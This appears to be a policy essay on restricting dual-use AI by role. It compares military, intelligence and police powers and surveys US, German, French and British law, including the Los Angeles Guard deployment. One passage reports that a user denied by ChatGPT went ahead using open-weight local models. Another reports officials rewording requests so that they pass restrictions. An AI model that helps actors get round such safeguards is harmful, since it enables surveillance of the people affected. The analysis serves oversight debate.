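# Role-restricted use of dual-use AI in defence and domestic security

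## What is a role restriction, and why separate soldiers from police?

Armies, intelligence agencies and police forces increasingly use the same general-purpose AI models, although the law gives each of them different powers over people. For much of 2024, about 2,500 US service members from the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit sailed the Pacific on three ships. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* reports that the Marines on board who sorted foreign intelligence used generative AI to do so for the first time. In Vannevar Labs' *Vannevar AI Tech Used in Pacific* (2025), an officer describes one routine task, in which the company's tool found every mention of the unit in the foreign media and summarised them for the commanders.

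The same kind of model could give a police force a digest of who plans to attend a protest march, if it were given the name of the march instead of the unit and local social media instead of the foreign press. Police already want such digests. Officers in Philadelphia scan social media for posts against AI data centres, according to a police document described in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos* covers a court filing that includes reports of Department of Homeland Security investigators using Clearview AI, a face-search product, to gather pictures of one protester going back more than a decade.

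Most people would judge the Marines' digest and the protest digest very differently. Their judgment would depend on who requested each digest, whom it was about, and which law applied, not on the software.

### Dual-use AI and two kinds of rule

Dual-use AI serves both civilian and military or security purposes without being rebuilt. For example, people use Claude, a model from Anthropic, to draft marketing emails. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), US Central Command also used it for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

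Many technologies have had both civilian and military uses, but they differ in how hard it is to move from one to the other. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) discusses this difficulty as the convertibility cost, which includes extra research, testing in military conditions and fitting to military hardware. When the convertibility cost is high, conversion is slow and outsiders can tell a civilian deployment from a military one. It is low for large general-purpose models. Hickey's example is a customer-support model that an army repurposes for intelligence analysis. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls the gap between civilian and military applications "unusually small".

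Hickey worries that one state will misread another's intentions. The same reasoning applies within a single state, probably with more force. If a model can easily be moved from a help desk to intelligence analysis, it can be moved even more easily from analysing foreigners to analysing citizens, since the task hardly changes. The problem is greatest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because their generality makes them easy to repurpose.

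A role restriction permits or forbids a use of AI depending on which body is acting and in what legal capacity. A use restriction forbids an activity, such as mass surveillance, whoever carries it out.

A use restriction on face recognition might forbid everyone, including the army, the police and private security firms, from using it to identify people at a peaceful demonstration. A role restriction might let military units use it at checkpoints overseas but not inside the country. For the media digest, a use restriction might forbid anyone from compiling files on people because of their political opinions. A role restriction might let an intelligence agency summarise foreign social media but let a police force summarise posts only within an open criminal investigation.

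The phrase "in what legal capacity" is needed because one person can hold more than one role while using the same laptop and model. A National Guard soldier under a governor's command may do police work where state law allows it. Once the president calls that soldier into federal service, the Posse Comitatus Act generally rules out police work because it makes it a crime to use federal forces to execute the law without express authority (Brennan Center, *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*).

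A use restriction is simpler to apply because it requires knowing only what the activity is. A role restriction also requires knowing who is doing it, but it can distinguish between users engaged in the same activity. It can therefore allow the Marines' digest without also allowing the protest digest.

### How the work of soldiers, police and spies differs

Role restrictions are useful only because the three kinds of organisation do different jobs. They differ in what force they may use, whom they answer to, how much suspicion they need before acting, and what courts can do afterwards.

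Soldiers and police follow different rules on the use of force. In an armed conflict, the law of war lets a soldier shoot an enemy fighter for belonging to the enemy force, even if the fighter poses no threat at that moment, unless the fighter has surrendered or is out of action through wounds. Police have no equivalent authority. In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), the US Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect merely to prevent escape; they need good reason to think the suspect is a serious danger to others. Intelligence agencies mostly gather information, and many have no power to arrest anyone. The statute that created the CIA, for example, denies it police powers.

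The chains of command differ as well. A soldier's orders come down a single chain from the head of government or head of state, and refusing a lawful order is an offence. American police are split among thousands of separate departments under mayors, sheriffs and governors, and prosecutors can decline to bring a case. Intelligence agencies answer to the executive, largely in secret, and a few legislators monitor them.

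For AI, the most important difference is probably the standard of suspicion. Police in most democracies are supposed to begin with a crime or a suspect. An American officer, for example, needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone and probable cause to arrest them. An intelligence analyst can begin with a pattern and look for people who fit it, even if nobody has broken a law, because the aim is to learn what a foreign power or an armed group is doing.

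Police software is moving towards the analyst's way of working. Flock Safety, which sells networks of licence-plate cameras, is testing a tool called OS Investigate. WIRED reconstructed the tool from exposed files, and The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026) summarises the findings. Of the ready-made prompts WIRED examined, 19 looked for patterns, and 14 needed no plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a period and a behaviour, and the tool returns the people or vehicles that match. The files did not show what checks run on Flock's servers, and the company has said that the features may change before any wider release. The shift is not confined to prototypes, however. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that police are moving from investigating known suspects to using people's movements to generate suspicion.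 *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) retells one of the ACLU's cases, in which an officer stopped a woman on a road trip, at first for staying too long in the left lane, and later told her that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns".

Courts see far more of police work than of military or intelligence work. A judge may have to approve a search beforehand, and a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence afterwards. The Clearview searches came to light when the protester's lawyer filed more than 100 pages of investigators' reports with a motion for disclosure. Enemy fighters have no such chance to challenge a target list. In war, the armed forces mostly do their own legal checks. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of recommended targets in Iran and to help evaluate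 whether striking them is legal. Where courts review intelligence work at all, they tend to do so in closed session, without hearing from the person being watched.

A tool can be tolerable in one setting and intolerable in another, even if the tool itself has no flaw. A rough guess about who belongs to an armed group may be useful to an analyst who will check it against other reports. The same guess about a driver can lead to a roadside stop, and the driver may never learn what prompted it.

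### Reasons for the separation, and the main reason against

The oldest reason for keeping soldiers out of policing is to protect rights. Armies train to defeat enemies, so an army that polices a population may treat it as an enemy. The Brennan Center traces parts of the US Bill of Rights to the British army's abuses against American colonists. It also describes a national tradition of seeing military interference in civilian affairs as a threat to democracy and personal liberty.

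A second reason to separate soldiers from police is to prevent coups. The army is usually the strongest armed body in a state. If it also polices the streets, runs the jails and keeps the files on political opponents, a general or president who wants to stay in power unlawfully has few other people to persuade. A separate police force with its own leaders increases the number of people who would have to cooperate.

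Commanders themselves often give a third reason, which is military readiness. A battalion guarding a courthouse is not training for war, and an army whose soldiers have confronted their own neighbours may find it harder to recruit.

These reasons do not apply equally well to AI. The readiness argument hardly applies, because software can be copied and a police force that runs a model takes no soldier away from an exercise. The coup argument applies in an altered form. Repression has always needed staff, who can refuse, leak or run out of hours. Clearview's prototype assistant, InquiryIQ, takes a face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses and associates. Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts* describes this work as shrinking from hours to minutes. Clearview has not released the tool to police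 and wants humans to verify its results. But labour costs have limited surveillance without any need for a law, and tools of this kind would remove that limit if they work.

The rights argument carries over best, but police can acquire military capabilities without involving soldiers or spies. They mostly adopt a method, the search for suspects by pattern. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle observes that capabilities once associated with the NSA or CIA are now for sale, and Jason Koebler of 404 Media calls buying from contractors a way to sidestep warrant requirements. A rule that only keeps the army's own systems away from the police would not cover these purchases.

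The main argument against separation is that emergencies and threats do not always fall within one institution's role. After an earthquake or a large terrorist attack, the army may be the only body with enough people and equipment. A foreign state's campaign against dissidents living abroad is a matter for both intelligence officers and local police. Another argument is that troops have sometimes protected people's rights, and US law still lets the president send soldiers to defend civil rights when a state cannot or will not do so.

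This is a good argument for exceptions, but it seems to me a weaker one for dropping the rule, and weaker for software than for troops. Police have to borrow helicopters and trained soldiers in a flood because both are scarce. A capable model is not scarce in that way, so a police force can have its own, under police rules, before the emergency starts. The force may instead lack the military's data or classified tools, and a rule can allow the military to lend those openly, for a stated purpose and a limited time.

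### Four instruments and five questions

Four kinds of instrument could impose a role restriction on frontier models. Developers publish usage policies, which set out what their models may and may not be used for, and can add further limits in contracts with particular customers. Governments can issue licences that depend on who will receive a product and how they will use it, as they already do for many exports. Developers can also build technical controls into the safety stack, which consists of the classifiers, refusals, monitoring and access rules around a deployed model. Legislatures can pass statutes that bind soldiers or police officers directly, whichever model they use.

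Each of these can be tested with the same five questions.

1. Can the role be defined? The National Guard soldier is one hard case. The FBI, which does both police and intelligence work, is another, and so is the private contractor who sells searches to whichever agency pays.

2. Can the role be observed? A request to summarise every post that mentions a certain name looks much the same from a barracks as from a police station. Somebody has to know which it is, from the account, the network, the data or an inspection. Flock's plan to make officers attach a case code to every search by the end of 2026 is one attempt, although a code is only as honest as the officer who types it.

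3. Who enforces the rule against the state? Ordinarily the state does the enforcing, and here it is the party under restraint. A company can withhold its product, but that may not stop the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help in planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and OpenAI banned the account. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and made use of AI models running on local machines. In an earlier case, which eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”* reports, the builders of a tool for monitoring protests had turned partly to a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, meaning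 one that anybody can download and run without the developer.

4. Does the rule survive a change of government or supplier? On 31 August 2026 the US Department of Defense added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, where Google's Gemini was already available. Users can pick a model for each task, and the department wants to avoid dependence on any one vendor, as Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, reports. That is sensible procurement. It also means that one supplier's limits may last only until the user picks another model. A government can push in the same direction, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits of its own.

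5. What does the rule cost legitimate users? Some 1.5 million Pentagon workers use GenAI.mil, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, and as that title suggests, some of what they do with it is paperwork. Plate readers find stolen cars. A restriction that makes a clerk prove a lawful purpose before every query, or that holds up a detective looking for a kidnapped child, will lose support quickly, and officials will look for ways around it.

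## How do states separate military and police work in law?

Most democracies keep soldiers out of ordinary policing, but their laws do it in different ways. The United States bars federal troops from enforcing the law unless Congress makes an exception. The German constitution allows soldiers to act at home only in the situations it lists. France gives much of its policing to a branch of the armed forces. Britain has no general ban, and ministers decide on each request for military help.

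### The American ban

Before the Civil War, a federal marshal who needed help could call on soldiers as well as bystanders. Such a group was called a posse comitatus, Latin for "the power of the county". The practice became controversial under the Fugitive Slave Act, which required marshals to seize people who had escaped slavery. In 1854 Attorney General Caleb Cushing defended the use of soldiers, arguing that they had the same duty to help a marshal as any citizen, even when they served in organised units under their own officers.

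After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South. By 1877 there was evidence that Republican governments in more than one southern state owed their survival to the army, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*. Democrats, who controlled the House, tried to ban this use of the army through its funding bill. The Republican Senate refused, and the session ended without funding for the army. In 1878 the House tried again with a new clause, which the Senate accepted with minor changes. According to Nunn (2024), in *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement*, white supremacists were returning to power, and Congress wanted to stop the army from interfering as southern states built the segregation system known as Jim Crow. Many Americans now value the rule as a safeguard of liberty, but it initially removed protection from Black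 Southerners.

The current wording of the Posse Comitatus Act, in the U.S. Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), sets a fine or up to two years in prison for anyone who "willfully uses" any part of those forces "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws". It exempts cases that the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises.

Until 2021 the act named only the Army and the Air Force, though Pentagon regulations applied the same rule to the Navy and Marines. The act still does not cover the Coast Guard, a branch of the armed forces to which Congress has given police powers. Congress has also directed Coast Guard members to sail on Navy ships that hunt drug smugglers. The sailors can find and follow a suspect boat, and the Coast Guard members can make the arrest.

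The phrase "execute the laws" has caused more trouble. Most courts now use tests that grew out of a siege in 1973, when about 200 members of the American Indian Movement occupied the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota. Federal officers surrounded the village with some military help. Prosecutors later charged several people with obstructing officers who were "lawfully engaged" in their duties, and the defendants replied that the military's part in the siege had made it unlawful. The judges in these cases asked different questions, which later courts have combined. Soldiers break the act if any of these is true:

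- Police make "direct active use" of military investigators, for example by having them question suspects.
- Military involvement "pervades the activities" of the police.
- Soldiers subject citizens to power that is "regulatory, prescriptive, or compulsory", such as an order to stop at a roadblock.

The vast majority of courts applying these tests found no violation, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the tests look strict. Nunn adds that some of those cases involved soldiers who had worked undercover for the police.

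One reason is that the act leaves the armed forces free to do military work, even if the police benefit. Military police can arrest a drunk driver on a base and hand the driver to the local sheriff, because keeping order on a base is a military purpose. Judges disagree about how closely soldiers' actions off the base must be tied to a military purpose.

In the case closest to modern software searches, Navy investigators looking for child pornography monitored computers throughout Washington state, not just those with a military link. Judges on the federal appeals court for the region threw out the evidence, saying the government's argument would let Navy agents stop drivers in downtown Seattle on the chance that one was in the military. A larger panel of the same court later agreed that the investigation had broken the rules against direct military involvement in policing, but allowed the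 evidence because the government was already correcting the problem.

### Direct and indirect help

The Wounded Knee rulings left commanders unsure how much they could help police. In 1981 Congress responded by passing support statutes, now sections 271 to 284 of Title 10, which governs the armed forces. The U.S. Code's *Military Support for Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* allows the armed forces to give police information, equipment, training and advice, and to maintain and operate equipment for them. Section 275 requires the Secretary of Defense to write rules barring service members from directly participating in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activities.

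Those rules are in the Department of Defense's *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013), an internal instruction revised in 2019. Unless an exception applies, the department's personnel may not stop vehicles, search, arrest, interview witnesses, collect evidence or control crowds for the police. They also may not put people, vehicles or "transactions" under surveillance for the police. They may give expert advice and pass on information acquired in the normal course of their own operations. For certain offences, including drug, immigration and terrorism offences, they may also fly reconnaissance aircraft.

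This line between direct and indirect help is easy to apply to an arrest but much harder to apply to analysis. In 2016 Congress allowed the armed forces to provide linguists and intelligence analysts, among other support, for operations against drug trafficking and international organised crime. An analyst who identifies a smuggler's phone number from a list of a hundred has more influence on the arrest than a soldier who drives the police to the house, yet both count as indirect help. The department's instruction does not apply to counternarcotics work, or to military intelligence units when they assist the police under their own separate rules.

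### How the president can lift the ban

Nunn counts 26 statutes that expressly let the military execute the law. Several are outdated, such as those that let the president send troops to protect federal timber in Florida or to defend an owner's rights to an island covered in guano, the bird droppings that Americans once used as fertiliser.

The Insurrection Act is the exception that matters most. It is a group of older laws, and the U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2023) sets out three routes for sending in troops:

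- Under section 251, a state asks for help against an insurrection. The request must come from its legislature, or from its governor if the legislature cannot meet.
- Under section 252, the president needs no request. It is enough that the president "considers" that unlawful obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- Section 253 tells the president to suppress violence or conspiracies that deprive a group of people of their constitutional rights when the state cannot or will not protect them. It also covers anything that "opposes or obstructs" federal law.

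Whichever legal basis the president uses, section 254 requires a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home within a limited time. The act does not define insurrection, set a deadline for withdrawing the troops or require a vote in Congress. Lawmakers widened it further in 2006 to cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks, then repealed that change in 2008.

The 1957 school crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, is a strong argument for a law that lets the president use soldiers to enforce federal court orders. The governor used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a white high school, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower sent part of the 101st Airborne Division to enforce the court's order and took the whole Arkansas National Guard into federal service, which left the governor without soldiers.

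An incident during the Los Angeles riots of 1992 showed the risk of using soldiers for police work. Seven Marines went with two police officers to a domestic violence call, and someone inside fired a shotgun through the door. One officer shouted "Cover me," meaning that the Marines should raise their weapons and be ready. Marines learn to respond to those words with suppressing fire. The Marines fired more than 200 bullets into the house, Nunn writes, and by luck killed nobody.

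Presidents have used the act less than its wording allows. Under a Justice Department opinion from the 1960s, it applies only in narrow circumstances, such as when an overwhelmed state asks for help or a court order needs enforcing. But the executive branch set this limit itself, and legal experts at a June 2026 session thought a court might hesitate to overrule a president who ignored it, because the act's text is so broad (Brookings, *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois*, 2026).

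The Pentagon also claims that a commander may use troops immediately when a large civil disturbance breaks out and nobody can reach the president. This power appears in no statute, and the Brennan Center notes that no court has tested the claim.

### The National Guard's three legal positions

The National Guard descends from the state militias, and its members usually serve their governor. Their duty status determines whether the Posse Comitatus Act binds them, and Nunn describes three such statuses.

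| Duty status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | The state | No |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government | Yes, unless an exception applies |

Soldiers themselves can lose track of which legal rules apply to them. In 1992 the California Guard was already working in Los Angeles when President George H. W. Bush took it into federal service. According to the Congressional Research Service, this may have hampered the Guard because of a mistaken belief that it could no longer do police work. The president had invoked the Insurrection Act, which lifts the ban on federal troops doing such work.

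Title 32 status is the weak point in the table. Congress created it in the 1950s to pay for training. In 1964 it added the words "other duty", and in 2006 it specified that this could include missions requested by the president or the Secretary of Defense. A governor can refuse such a request, but Nunn points out that there are 53 governors of states and territories with a Guard, and the president needs only one to agree. That governor's soldiers then carry out the president's mission on federal pay and are not bound by the Posse Comitatus Act.

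The District of Columbia Guard is an even more unusual case. It always answers to the president, yet the Justice Department holds that it can serve as a local militia to which the act does not apply. Both arrangements have been used in the deployment in Washington that began in August 2025.

### Germany's closed list

Congress can add an exception to the American ban by ordinary law, but a new exception in Germany requires amending the constitution, the Basic Law. Under Article 87a, the armed forces exist for defence, and the state may deploy them for anything else only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. An amendment takes a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat, which represents the sixteen states.

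German law allows soldiers to do police work in only a few situations, and most of these rules date from 1968. During a war or a formally declared state of tension, soldiers may protect civilian property and direct traffic as far as defence requires. If an imminent danger threatens the democratic order and the police cannot cope, soldiers may help them guard property and fight "organised and militarily armed insurgents". They must stop helping if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it.

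Article 35 of Germany's Basic Law covers natural disasters and "especially serious accidents". A German state may ask for troops. If the emergency affects more than one state, the federal government may send them without a request, and the Bundesrat may call them back.

The hardest question has been whether a terrorist attack from the air counts as an accident. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck that power down in February 2006. It held that killing the passengers to save people on the ground would treat them as mere objects and violate their human dignity. It also held that soldiers acting under Article 35 were there to help the police, and so could not use specifically military weapons such as a fighter jet's missiles. The dignity objection did not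 apply to an aircraft that was empty or carried only attackers.

In July 2012 all the judges of the court together revised the second reason. They decided that soldiers may use military weapons under Article 35, but only as a last resort in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. Danger from a crowd of demonstrators does not qualify. In an emergency that crosses state lines, the whole cabinet must make the decision, however little time there is. Reinhard Gaier, the only dissenting judge, objected that the court had in effect amended the constitution.

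Drone sightings over power stations and other sensitive sites in Germany have risen since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025) would therefore amend the Aviation Security Act. Before the bill, soldiers who helped a German state against drones could not use weapons or other countermeasures on them. The bill would let them do so to prevent an especially serious accident.

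The bill also speeds up the decision when a single state asks for help. Previously the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in, had to decide in consultation with the interior ministry. Under the bill, defence ministry officials can decide and need only inform the interior ministry. The cabinet rule from 2012 still applies to emergencies affecting more than one state.

The lower house passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The governing conservatives and Social Democrats voted for it together with the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The Bundesrat then let it through, as reported in *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, a critical article in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt.

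Parliament changed only the statute, so the new power still has to fit the wording of Article 35. The article probably covers a drone carrying explosives towards a chemical plant, but probably not one photographing the plant, since no accident is about to happen. Many of the reported flights look like reconnaissance, so some critics blame the Basic Law for a gap in Germany's defences. *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) proposes that the armed forces deal with spy drones over military sites and the state police with those over civilian ones.

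### Soldiers as police, and soldiers on request

French law defines the National Gendarmerie as an armed force established to ensure the execution of the laws, which is almost exactly what American law forbids the US Army to do. Its about 100,000 members hold military rank and often live in barracks. They police the countryside and small towns, which make up most of France's territory and have about half its people, while a civilian force polices the cities.

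French gendarmes are part of the military, but who directs them depends on the task. Since 2009 they have answered to the interior minister for police work and to the armed forces minister for military missions, while prosecutors or investigating judges direct their criminal investigations. The rest of the military may help keep public order only after a formal requisition from the civil authorities.

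The main advantage of this design is that gendarmes are trained for a career in policing, so they are less likely than the Marines in Los Angeles to misunderstand a police officer. The drawback is that you can infer little about what a gendarme may do from a rule about "the armed forces". If a company licensed an AI model to the French armed forces without further limits, gendarmes policing villages could use it.

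In Britain, a police force or ministry that lacks people or equipment can ask for military help through the government, under a procedure called military aid to the civil authorities. Defence ministers normally have to approve the request. Under official guidance, the requester should show that it cannot get what it needs elsewhere in time. The procedure rests on common law, the Crown's traditional powers and a few statutes. By default, the soldiers gain no police powers and may use reasonable force or make an arrest only as any other citizen may. After the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, soldiers took over guard duty at places such as Parliament, which freed armed police to patrol elsewhere.

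The British system is quick and flexible, but the ministers who request military help sit in the same cabinet as those who approve it, and no general rule limits how long the help can last. Troops went to Northern Ireland in August 1969 to support the police, and the operation lasted until July 2007. During that time, Parliament gave soldiers their own powers to stop, search and arrest people.

### Where the designs leave gaps

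In all four countries, civilians normally decide when soldiers may do police work, and soldiers can assist the police more easily than they can replace them. Both principles could apply to AI. The difficulties are in deciding who counts as a soldier, what counts as policing, and who can lift the restriction.

A rule about soldiers may not cover the people who run the software. The Department of Defense's instruction applies to its civilian employees and the contractors who support it, but exempts civilian employees from the restrictions on police work unless a military officer directly controls them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, has gone further and concluded that civilian employees are not part of the armed forces for the purposes of the Posse Comitatus Act. Most courts that have dealt with the point have assumed that they are, so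 the restrictions might or might not apply to a civilian data analyst at a Navy office.

Police work that involves no physical contact is even harder to classify. In 1991 the Office of Legal Counsel approved the use of military aircraft to scan private property with infrared cameras for the police. The office reasoned that when Congress barred soldiers from searches, it meant at most searches involving physical contact with people or their property. The executive branch has also argued that soldiers may monitor licence-plate readers at border crossings without executing the law. By that reasoning, a soldier who ran an AI model over a city's plate records and sent the police a list of suspects might not break the act. The Pentagon's own ban on surveillance for the police would probably forbid this, but the Pentagon can change that ban without asking Congress.

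German judges instead ask whether the state is using its soldiers as an instrument of public power in a way that interferes with people's rights, and a show of force can be enough. German law also counts the processing of personal data as an interference with rights, so this test may apply to a software search more readily than the American tests do.

The power to lift the restriction is most concentrated in the United States, where the Insurrection Act leaves the decision to the president. The American ban is also hard for outsiders to enforce, because it is a criminal law and the Justice Department would have to prosecute people who were often carrying out the wishes of the same administration. The Congressional Research Service found no officially reported prosecution in the 140 years to 2018, although there seem to have been two soon after the ban became law, and it credits the military's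 own restraint for most of the compliance. In Germany, private citizens can go to court themselves. Those who brought the 2006 case, among them lawyers and an airline captain, argued that they flew often enough to be at risk, and they won before the air force had ever used the power.

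## How well have the limits on troops and military equipment held?

In the United States, Congress itself made the first large exception to the limits. In the 1980s many members of both parties wanted the armed forces to help fight drug smuggling, and they saw the Posse Comitatus Act as an obstacle.

### The drug war

Prosecutors have hardly ever used the act, but during the 1981 debate on military support for the police, the Republican congressman Harold Sawyer complained that lower-level commanders were reluctant to help because they feared prosecution (Mirasola, *The War on Drugs and Trump's Domestic Uses of the Military*).

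The Pentagon did not want counterdrug work either. Four years after the support statutes took effect, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called using the military against drugs "pretty absurd". Congress kept pushing, and its committees held at least 18 hearings on the subject between 1982 and 1990. Congress made the Pentagon the lead agency for detecting drug shipments by air and sea, and told it to train in smuggling areas where possible. It also set up a separate counterdrug fund, which now regularly receives more than $1 billion a year.

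The defence act for 1989 created a way around the Posse Comitatus Act by letting the Pentagon fund governors who used their National Guard against drugs. Those soldiers stayed under state command, so the ban did not apply to them. Mirasola sees this as the start of a practice of giving federal missions to soldiers who are not legally in federal service.

The executive branch had long claimed that the president could use troops to protect federal property and the mail without asking Congress. In 1971, before a large protest against the Vietnam War, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel extended this "protective power" to any federal function, so that troops could make sure federal employees got to work. The Trump administration relied on this broader version in Los Angeles in 2025.

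### Los Angeles

On 6 June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, began a series of raids in Los Angeles. Crowds gathered, and some protesters threw concrete at federal officers and tried to ram a garage gate with large rubbish containers. The next day, President Trump called the California National Guard into federal service against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes. The Pentagon soon commanded about 4,000 Guard soldiers and 700 Marines there.

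Trump used section 12406 of Title 10 rather than the Insurrection Act. The section lets the president call up the Guard in an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

California sued, and Judge Charles Breyer held a three-day trial in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) sets out the evidence. At an early briefing, every officer present agreed that federalised soldiers could not do police work, and the training slides listed 12 forbidden activities. But the Pentagon then told the task force, at first only orally, that four of these (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) were allowed if soldiers were protecting federal property, staff or functions. Because ICE agents are federal staff wherever they go, the exception could apply anywhere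 in the country.

An Army representative coached federal agencies on how to word their requests for troops. The representative told them to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance", and explained in an email that troops could not do anything that couldn't be reworded as a "protection" term. Rewording a request in this way does not necessarily change what the troops do. An AI developer that relies on government users to state their purpose could easily face the same problem.

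Soldiers accompanied ICE on about three-quarters of its operations in the Los Angeles area until mid-July. More than 300 also supported about 200 federal agents in a raid on a marijuana farm in Mecca, over 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, although nobody had identified a specific threat there. In Carpinteria, investigators asked for soldiers to help block traffic because they would otherwise have needed more of their own people.

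In July about 80 soldiers took part in an operation at MacArthur Park in Los Angeles. Federal agents marched across the park while soldiers waited at its edges in military vehicles. The plan called the mission a "show of presence". It listed only one risk of staying away, which was that the public might think less of the federal government's ability to respond.

On 2 September 2025 Breyer ruled that the administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. He found that it had systematically used armed soldiers and military vehicles to set up perimeters, block traffic, control crowds and display a military presence. His order barred the troops in California from such work, and from arrests, searches, patrols, evidence collection and interrogation, unless a valid exception applied. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Newsom v. Trump*, he rejected the government's argument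 that section 12406 was itself an exception.

The ruling was the clearest judicial finding in decades that a president's troops had broken the act, but it did not remove the troops from the streets. Two days later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it. In January 2026 a three-judge panel put the appeal on hold until the court had decided related cases (Ninth Circuit, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July.

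### How the courts ended the deployments

The troops left as a result of a separate dispute over whether Trump could call up the Guard at all. On 12 June 2025 Breyer ruled that the situation did not meet the conditions in section 12406 and ordered Trump to return the Guard to Newsom's control. A week later the Ninth Circuit put that order on hold. It decided that Trump had probably acted lawfully, because judges owe the president great deference on this question and the statute does not require a complete inability to enforce the law.

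The administration had a reasonable case at that point. Protesters had thrown a Molotov cocktail and briefly trapped an ICE agent in a car. Evidence at trial showed that the soldiers' presence discouraged people from interfering with arrests. In Camarillo, federal agents cancelled a request for troops, then renewed it after a crowd threw rocks and damaged vehicles. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Orders Trump to End National Guard Troop Deployment in LA* (2025), argued that the troops were needed because local leaders had refused to stop violent riots. The federal government needs some way to enforce its laws where local officials oppose them, as it did in Little Rock under Eisenhower.

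Breyer found that local police in Los Angeles had kept control of the situation. In the first two days of protests, only one officer was recorded as injured, hit on the wrist by a thrown object. By December the administration's case was weaker still, because the protests had long since died down and ICE was working without much interference. The government nevertheless argued that once the first call-up was valid, no court could review later extensions. Breyer rejected this because it would have let a president keep a state's soldiers indefinitely. The troops left Los Angeles on 15 December.

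Eight days later the Supreme Court ruled against the administration in Trump v. Illinois, a case about the Guard in Chicago. The vote was 6–3, according to Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026). The case depended on the meaning of "regular forces" in section 12406. The administration read the phrase to mean civilian federal officers, such as ICE agents, but the majority thought it probably meant the regular armed forces.

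On that reading, a president who relies on this part of section 12406 must show that the regular army could not execute the laws in a situation where it could legally try. The Posse Comitatus Act usually makes it illegal for the army to execute the laws, and the administration had named no exception that applied in Illinois. It had argued that the soldiers would only protect federal agents, which does not count as executing the laws. But in that case this part of section 12406 did not apply, because it covers only executing the laws. The Posse Comitatus Act therefore limited the president in a civil case, although prosecutors almost never bring criminal charges under it.

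The Illinois case also depended on the facts. A lower-court judge had found the government's accounts of violence in Chicago unreliable, in part because two of them cited arrests without mentioning that grand juries had refused to indict at least three of those arrested. States United's *National Guard Deployment Litigation* quotes the judge's complaint that officials were treating protests as riots.

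On 31 December Trump said he would stop trying to deploy the Guard against the wishes of officials in California, Illinois and Oregon. The administration then tried to drop its appeals, and Chief Judge Murguia (2026) dismissed the Oregon cases in February. California objected to a dismissal because it wanted an opinion that would guide later cases. On 23 October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the Los Angeles call-up was probably illegal. Somin (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* that the panel held that courts can review such decisions, owe the president only limited deference, and should read "rebellion" narrowly.

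These decisions leave a president other options. The Supreme Court's order was interim and did not limit the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that the majority's reading might lead presidents to send regular troops instead of the Guard.

### Deployments with a governor's consent

The deployments that lasted were mostly those that did not require the president to override a governor. In August 2025 Trump mobilised the District of Columbia's Guard, which always answers to him, and seven governors sent more than 1,300 soldiers from their own states. US Marshals deputised Guard members in the city to do police work. A federal judge ruled against the deployment in November, but an appeals court let it continue, noting that Washington is a federal district, not a state. In January 2026 the Army secretary extended the deployment to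 the end of the year.

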